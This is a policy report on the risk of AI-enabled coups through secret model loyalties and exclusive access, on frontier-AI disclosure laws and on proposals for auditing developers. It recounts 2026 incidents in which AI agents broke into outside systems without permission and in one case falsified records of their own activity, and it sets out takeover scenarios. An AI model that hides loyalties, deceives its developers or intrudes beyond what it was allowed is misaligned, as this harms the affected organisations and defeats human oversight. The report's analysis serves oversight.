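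A secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. For example, an executive might replace his company's researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, then order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the armed forces would buy AI descended from these models, or weapons the models designed, and military inspectors would find nothing wrong.

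Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. They distinguish a secret loyalty from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal model would pursue its master's interests flexibly in situations nobody had planned for. Inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025, but they expect it to become easier as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people will be watching. Detection may also improve, but auditors could have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its models and training data.

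Davidson acknowledges a serious obstacle. A general model would probably have to help design hundreds of specialised systems rather than control every drone and robot directly. The plotters would have to keep control of all these systems while contractors and military security staff examined the designs, which he thinks might be impossible. But he also suggests that controlling 10 per cent of them could be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

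### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than anyone else, even if the government and the army used very little AI. Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best models to narrow. The number of frontier developers may fall as training becomes more expensive, or because a government merges them into one project. Inside each developer, access may shrink to a few executives or officials. Many employees currently use the strongest models because their research requires it, but they would no longer need access if AI did the research.

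Automated research could also widen the gap between developers. Davidson and colleagues cite a then-forthcoming estimate by Davidson of a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a lead of a few months could be equivalent to years of progress at recent rates.

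Davidson and colleagues acknowledge several trends that work against concentration. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so less wealthy developers can often copy a frontier capability within a year or two. Thieves may also steal model weights. They consider these trends weaker than the pressures towards concentration, though that judgement depends heavily on the acceleration they predict.

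Filan asks why other people would not use their own powerful AI to stop a plotter. Davidson and colleagues largely agree, saying that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had the same capabilities. Exclusive access removes this defence and makes the other two risk factors worse. For example, a head of state could ask an AI adviser how to get loyal robots into the army, and an executive with the best hacking tools could hide a secret loyalty from auditors. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose, among other remedies, that developers share capabilities with several independent groups and that armed forces buy from more than one supplier.

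One of their paths to a coup shows how exclusive access could be enough without any disloyal AI:

1. A government puts all frontier AI development under its own control for reasons of national security.
2. The president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced hacking capabilities to themselves.
3. The armed forces gradually replace soldiers with robots. The same AI has designed many of them, so they share the same weaknesses.
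4. The legislature opposes the president, who hacks many of the military systems at once. He disables some and uses the others to impose martial law.
5. With the armed forces in disarray, he dissolves the legislature and rules alone.

The robots in this story might have had a sound chain of command and no hidden loyalties. But the president could not have seized control this way if human soldiers were still doing the fighting, so this path requires a level of military automation that no country has reached.

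### How likely a coup is

Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many powerful people would try to seize power, but they think the danger deserves attention anyway. In the interview, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent and calls the figure "very made up". He considers it fairly likely that a few companies will develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that anyone will take a flagrant step, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI, or that the attempt would work, and he gives each of these roughly 40 per cent. Multiplying them gives 16 per cent, and he wonders whether the total should be higher because a company and a head of state offer separate routes to a coup.

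The number is best read as a sign that Davidson takes the risk seriously. Mature democracies have rarely had military coups, which gives some reason to expect a lower risk, but that record comes from a time when every army was made up of people. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power are a more familiar danger, and Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as examples. He thinks the risk is even greater in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader already has most of the necessary power.

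### Was the Mythos release exclusive access?

This debate gained a real case in 2026. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that on 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it would release only to selected users. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a fixed set of critical-infrastructure companies access so that they could repair their own systems first.

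In *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. The think tank argues that a lasting restriction would leave a few companies and US agencies in control of AI and draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems.

A year earlier, Davidson and colleagues had predicted that developers would probably keep advanced hacking capabilities from the public for safety reasons, and they listed this as one cause of exclusive access. They do not oppose early use by defenders but want several people to monitor and review it.

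Mythos only partly fits their description. Anthropic chose who could use the model, which did concentrate power, but several outside companies had access, and there was no robot army for a hacker to capture. The weeks or months of internal deployment before the announcement were arguably a closer match. Even a company that intends to release everything has such a period with each new model. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had developed by March 2024 and released in June.

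Later events showed how much control a provider also has over the public. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to an older model. According to the Stimson Center, Fable notified users of the switch except when it flagged them for suspected distillation. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible on 11 June. For two days, some users could receive weaker answers without knowing why, although this was not a secret loyalty.

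The government then showed that Anthropic could decide who used its model only as long as the government allowed it. On 12 June, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both products because complying with the rule was so complicated.

How much the restriction matters depends partly on how long it lasts. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier, and it expects an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. This weakens its warning about concentrated power, because the advantage from any one model would be brief. A developer that keeps producing better models can still stay six to nine months ahead, but at the pace of progress in Lambert's estimate, that lead looks more like a head start for defenders than a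 way to take over a country. The same lead would be far more dangerous if automated research ever produced three years of progress in four months.

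## Disclosure laws for large AI developers and how they have worked

Only the developer knows how it uses an unreleased model, or whether it is giving some customers weaker answers without telling them. Transparency requirements force it to share part of what it knows. Four laws set such requirements for the largest developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act. The New York and Illinois laws do not apply until January 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

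Anyone drafting a transparency requirement must decide what the developer discloses, to whom and when, who checks the disclosure, and what happens if it is false or missing. One bad choice can undermine the others. A 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents achieves nothing if the law defines an incident so narrowly that no event qualifies, and a candid report does little for the public if it goes to an agency that must keep it confidential.

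| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | Safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of internal-use risks, critical safety incidents | Safety framework, reports on new models, safety incidents | Largely as in California, plus audit results | Technical documentation, safety framework, model reports, serious incidents |
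| To whom | The public; incidents and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; incidents go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; incidents go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Mainly the Commission's AI Office |
| When (incidents) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
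| Who checks | The attorney general, without routine audits | The state office, without compulsory audits | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
| What follows | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

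The California entries come from the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The 72-hour deadline for Illinois comes from a summary of the Illinois Act by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, but CSIS gives 15 days in its comparison of state bills.

The European code of practice is voluntary. It describes how a company can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance some other way.

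### Developers write their own rules

The central document under all four laws is a safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will find and reduce the most serious risks. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the point at which a capability counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. The company decides how to address each one. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

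However, SB 53 makes the company's answers binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The developer can change the framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every major model before its own staff use it, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. Only the first has made a promise that a prosecutor could easily show it had broken.

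A framework also covers only the dangers listed in the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

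Most of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe therefore fall outside California's framework. A developer does not have to disclose that three executives have exclusive use of its best model, or that an army is buying robots that obey the head of state. A model's secret loyalty might count as escaping the user's control, but only if it created a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The European code is broader and covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, but neither is the same as an actor's leverage.

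SB 53 has more effect on the timing of publication. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that usually reports such tests. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outsiders took part in them, by the day it releases a new model above the compute threshold. It can black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

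### Models in-house and the people who work on them

Internal use of a model does not trigger a public report under SB 53, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

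Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about three months before releasing it, so a quarterly summary could have reached the state around the time of the model's public release. The reporting duty still gives officials information they would not otherwise have.

Employees are the other source of information about what happens inside a company. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

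The weakness of the Act's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a hidden instruction while fixing the billing system is probably not covered, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a violation of the Act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

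New York removed whistleblower protection from its bill, which CSIS regards as a missed opportunity. California's Act requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the employee who made a report monthly and brief directors quarterly. Illinois imposes the same three duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites them as going further than California. CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice gives few details on whistleblowing, but that the EU's general whistleblowing directive is already quite strict.

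### Who checks, and what a false statement costs

For most of 2026, California's SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force in the United States, and it had no inspectors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed this out before the law took effect, predicting in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to CSIS, California's legislators added an outside assessment to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it.

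Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Starting in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Carahsoft's summary, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting a process to showing that it works, though the auditor still assesses the company against a framework that the company wrote.

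The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the minimum revenue for a large developer, and 0.005 per cent of the $20 billion annual revenue of the hypothetical laboratory in the earlier comparison of triggers. The European maximum for that laboratory would be $600 million. California's limit applies to each violation, so its penalties can add up, but only the attorney general can sue for them.

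California's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. Developers in the lower tier must publish a basic report and disclose critical safety incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do either. The Act penalizes large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### The incidents of 2026

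In 2026, AI agents from several developers accessed outside computer systems without permission. These incidents are the best test so far of whether the laws reveal important facts. The most serious was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, traced how California officials handled it. The dates of the attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* covers the contact with US government websites.

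| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned | Who disclosed first | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Saw irregular activity in May; linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | No, according to state officials |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Tests dating back to April | By 30 July at the latest | Public: 30 July | Anthropic | No, according to Mission Local |
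| A German website (OpenAI) | May | No date in Mission Local's account | Public: 4 September | Reuters | No, according to Mission Local |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites (OpenAI) | Summer | During a review of its models' behaviour | Public: late September | OpenAI | Apparently not |

The last case is less clear-cut than the others because OpenAI described it only as unexpected interaction with the sites. Mission Local reports that Meta's agents also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

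None of these facts became public because a frontier AI law required it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The public learned about the German website from Reuters about four months after the event. To their credit, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the other two cases themselves, but they chose what to reveal and when.

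At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The statute shows why he might reach that view. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
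- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody died in the attack, so only the last category could apply. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified some records of their own activity, which looks like deception of the developer. The exception for evaluations doesn't clearly apply, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception, and this was a test of cybersecurity skills. The state's conclusion is easiest to defend on the remaining condition, that the behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether it did is debatable, and the developer makes the first judgement in private.

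Even for a reportable incident, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell only the state, not the organisation whose systems the agents entered, and the report would have been exempt from public records requests. If the 15-day deadline had started when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, it would have expired on 4 August, long after Hugging Face had told the public.

New York and Illinois would have shortened that deadline to three days, but their laws were still months from taking effect, and both follow California's approach closely. The European code fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to CSIS, and doesn't require that anyone be hurt. But it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model under test, and the report would have gone to the AI Office.

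State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. He said so while running for Congress, and nobody can test the claim. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI makes the narrower argument that SB 1047 would have started work on compulsory audits sooner.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face attack. It would also be useful for developers to report such conduct to the affected organisation, so that the organisation could protect itself without waiting for the state.

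### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials have relied largely on general powers to pursue these incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September. At the end of that month he served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, were also seeking information from OpenAI, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was examining the whole industry.

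California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. Public nuisance is a much older legal idea than SB 53. The deception accusation shows how published safety claims can matter in court even without a safety standard, because a prosecutor can compare them with the company's conduct. The case was two weeks old at the start of December, far too early for a ruling.

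It is harder to tell whether companies have obeyed SB 53 in less publicized matters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### The attempt to override the states

Federal law can override state law (preemption), and the Trump administration has tried to use this against state AI rules. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those rules, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out.

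Political pressure has worked faster than litigation against disclosure requirements. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told a leading state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

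The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The July version would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective, although Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text.

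*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The version that protects stronger state laws therefore has better prospects than it did in the summer. The industry's complaint about inconsistent rules has some merit, and the differing deadlines for reporting incidents are a small example. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's.

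### The longer European record

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how transparency duties work over several years, but the EU's Digital Services Act has a longer record. It requires the largest platforms to publish their assessments of risks to society, keep a searchable archive of advertisements, give researchers access to data and pay for a yearly independent audit. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

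The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three violations, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. X's archive of advertisements left out important information, such as who had paid for them. X also obstructed researchers who wanted public data, and its design misled users by letting people buy the blue tick that had once shown that X had verified an account.

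Other cases have ended without a fine. On the day of the X decision, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive. In October 2025, it had reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data.

The X case took two years, which is slow, but it shows that a regulator can enforce transparency against a company owned by one of the world's richest men. American officials attacked the fine as hostile to American companies, and a regulator that acts against a leading AI developer should expect a similar reaction.

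The violations were also fairly easy to check, since anyone can search an archive and see that the buyer's name is missing. It is much harder for an investigator to check whether a developer has followed a safety framework that promises "appropriate" mitigations, so European success with advertising archives is weak evidence that frontier AI frameworks will be equally enforceable. The AI Office could need even longer than two years, because it may first have to decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment.

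### Disclosure without a standard of safety

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) argues that the state laws require too little, because no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. A company can comply by publishing a poor framework and following it. ARI adds that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

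The claim holds for the American state laws but is too broad for Europe. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to keep their models adequately secure, so the Commission can in principle reject a framework as insufficient. How much this adds depends on what the Commission treats as adequate. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August.

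ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes an alternative in which a federal regulator would write minimum standards for five areas, including cyber capabilities, automated AI research and loss of control. Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the minimum standards. The Illinois audit checks only whether the company follows its framework. In an emergency, officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, but they would have to petition a court for a longer halt.

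Supporters of disclosure reply that governments can't write good standards until they know the risks. The argument goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Governor Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence while they design their own precautions.

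The history of compute thresholds supports this reply. If legislators had based detailed safety standards on the size of pretraining runs in early 2024, they would soon have had to rewrite them for reasoning models. Disclosure also leaves companies free to try different methods, and a regulator can later require the ones that work.

Governments can act before they have complete knowledge. Officials already know that an agent under test should not enter a stranger's computer system, and they could require developers to prevent that without settling how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. ARI's proposal also includes disclosure, through confidential quarterly filings on how much of a company's own research AI has taken over, so the disagreement is over whether minimum standards should come with disclosure or after it.

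California seems to be moving towards safety and security standards for AI developers. On 18 November it published recommendations for legislation that include such standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The argument for learning first also depends on the laws producing useful information. Singer and colleagues accept that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary will not name the models involved, according to Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters. If companies interpret the definition of a critical safety incident as the state did in August, the first summary could omit all of the 2026 break-ins.

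## Opening AI research to auditors or to the public

Disclosure laws rely on developers to describe themselves. Some proposals would go further by letting outsiders examine the research directly. These outsiders could be a few auditors bound to secrecy, thousands of scientists, or anyone curious.

### The case against secret development

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the public must know what the most advanced systems can do. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before 2030.

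He guessed that the public at the time typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being ordered to stop. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

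Kokotajlo thinks even unscrupulous executives would want to tell the president about the project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already agreed to keep it out of Chinese hands would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that this small group wrongly concludes its AI does what they intended, with too few experts involved to catch the mistake. If the AI did obey them, they would have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse it. For example, they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial for earlier reckless decisions.

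He used to think openness would make the race between developers worse. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo suggests that developers publish their internal models' test scores, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models, and maintain a public "safety case", a reasoned argument that the system is safe. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo does not want developers to publish the weights. He is more confident in his argument than in these particular measures.

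A commenter on the essay replied that informing people does not spread power, because whoever chooses the AI's goals still holds it. If developers told the president, the commenter argued, power would pass to him. Brin's reciprocal transparency met a similar objection. The objection is strongest if outsiders learn of the project late, because a legislature or court that hears of it a year earlier can still use its powers.

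### Four degrees of openness

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which includes a proposal called Plan A. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly, and each would verify the other's compliance without having to trust it. The accompanying transparency plan also requires that weights stay safe from foreign spies and that consumers keep access to frontier models. It compares four arrangements:

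| Arrangement | Who sees the research | New training runs? | Estimated leak of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others get redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
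| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | No estimate |

Algorithmic progress means better methods of building and training models. The project's members call their percentages very rough, say they are not security experts, and invite security experts to make their own forecasts. If the guesses are about right, filtering prevents only 30 per cent of the leakage that full openness would allow, mainly because researchers go home with the ideas in their heads. Algorithmic security prevents almost 80 per cent, but everyone else must then trust auditors who can report almost nothing.

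The project recommends total research transparency. It would separate research data centres, which train models and run experiments, from inference data centres, which run approved models for customers. Technology companies would still own and operate the research centres, while American and Chinese auditors made sure that they recorded their work in three databases:

- A closed database holds the weights, the model's internal activity, and some of the training data and settings. No human can view it directly.
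- An internal database holds everything else, including code and the models' written reasoning. Researchers on site can read it.
- A public database records whatever enters or leaves the research centres. Anyone can ask for material from the internal database, which then becomes public.

To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. A megabyte can hold the text of a long novel, so code and research notes would get out easily. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes and would take 23 days to send, even using the entire channel. A thief would also have to disguise the traffic, because everyone could read a copy of it. Members of the public could buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as company researchers.

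Customers' use of AI would get much more privacy, depending on the risk:

- Extreme risk covers AI that does AI research. It runs only in the research centres, under special controls.
- High risk covers AI that helps build robots or chipmaking equipment, or that does research relevant to engineered pandemics. The data centres must log what it does, and safety researchers can read the logs.
- Lower risk covers almost everything else, including chatbots and most work in medicine, law and architecture. Providers can run these services without keeping any record.

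Someone could therefore ask a chatbot about a divorce unobserved, while a virologist using AI to study pandemic strains would be observed. But only models behind the frontier may run without records, so anyone who wanted the newest model's advice on a divorce would have to accept that a safety researcher might read the conversation. This is still far less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tags.

The project chose full openness mainly because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Without openness, officials deciding which methods to ban would depend on experts from the companies they regulate. Openness would also weaken the incentive to use dangerous methods. For example, a company that could improve its models by letting them reason in unreadable strings of numbers has a reason to try this in secret, because a competitor may be doing the same. If competitors could copy the method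 at once, the company would gain little and its own model would be harder to monitor.

The project also says that total research transparency "basically kills" the threat of secret loyalties, because people could trace how a model acquired its goals. That claim is too strong, because a loyalty could enter through the training data, and the plan keeps a significant fraction of that data in the closed database, where nobody is allowed to read it. Auditors would still need a way to check it.

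### Checking data without seeing it

Structured transparency is a set of tools for checks of this kind. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues describe its aim as settling who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. Ordinary disclosure gives little control over these things. The sender can alter a file before sharing it, and the recipient can copy it and pass it on. Files also reveal more than necessary, just as a barman who checks a customer's age on a driving licence also learns their height.

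Sending the file to a trusted intermediary solves these problems but creates what Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. The intermediary now knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to watch it. Structured transparency instead brings the question to the data. Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer's closed training data teaches a model to favour one executive:

1. The auditor writes a program that counts passages telling the model to protect the executive.
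2. The developer runs the program on its own machines, and encryption or secure hardware keeps the auditor from seeing the data.
3. The auditor receives only the count, with a little random noise so that nobody can work back to a single passage.
4. Digital signatures show which data the program read, and a cryptographic proof shows that the developer ran the program unaltered.
5. The system accepts no program until several parties, such as the developer, a regulator and a civil-liberties group, have approved it.

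The paper's main real-world example is the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a joint project of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. The project planned to use a software library called PySyft to let outside researchers audit the two companies' proprietary recommender systems, which decide which posts or products to show each user. The audits had not yet taken place when Bluemke and colleagues wrote, so the case shows that two large companies agreed to try the method, but not how well it works.

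Some of the cryptography needs heavy computation, and according to the paper, the field still lacked general-purpose software for widespread use. In the example, the signature is also worth little unless someone recorded the data during training, because the developer could otherwise sign a cleaned-up copy. A larger problem is that the program finds only what the auditor thought to look for, so it could miss data that teaches a model to obey the executive without mentioning him.

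### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators have run into the same problem with written questions. An evaluator at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, described it in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questionnaires to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

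The evaluator would like total research transparency but doubts it will happen, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The evaluator thinks it is more realistic to hope for auditors who work inside the companies.

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

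On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. The accord is voluntary and does not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

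Anthropic acted first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The agreements differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Notable limit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Access began in October |
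| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish | Under way in October |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations and attempts to defeat safeguards | More limited access than METR | Early in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | OpenAI selects which employees it can interview | Four-month pilot, announced in November |
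| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run | Announced in November |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models | Six-week pilot, due to start in early December |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Announced in November |

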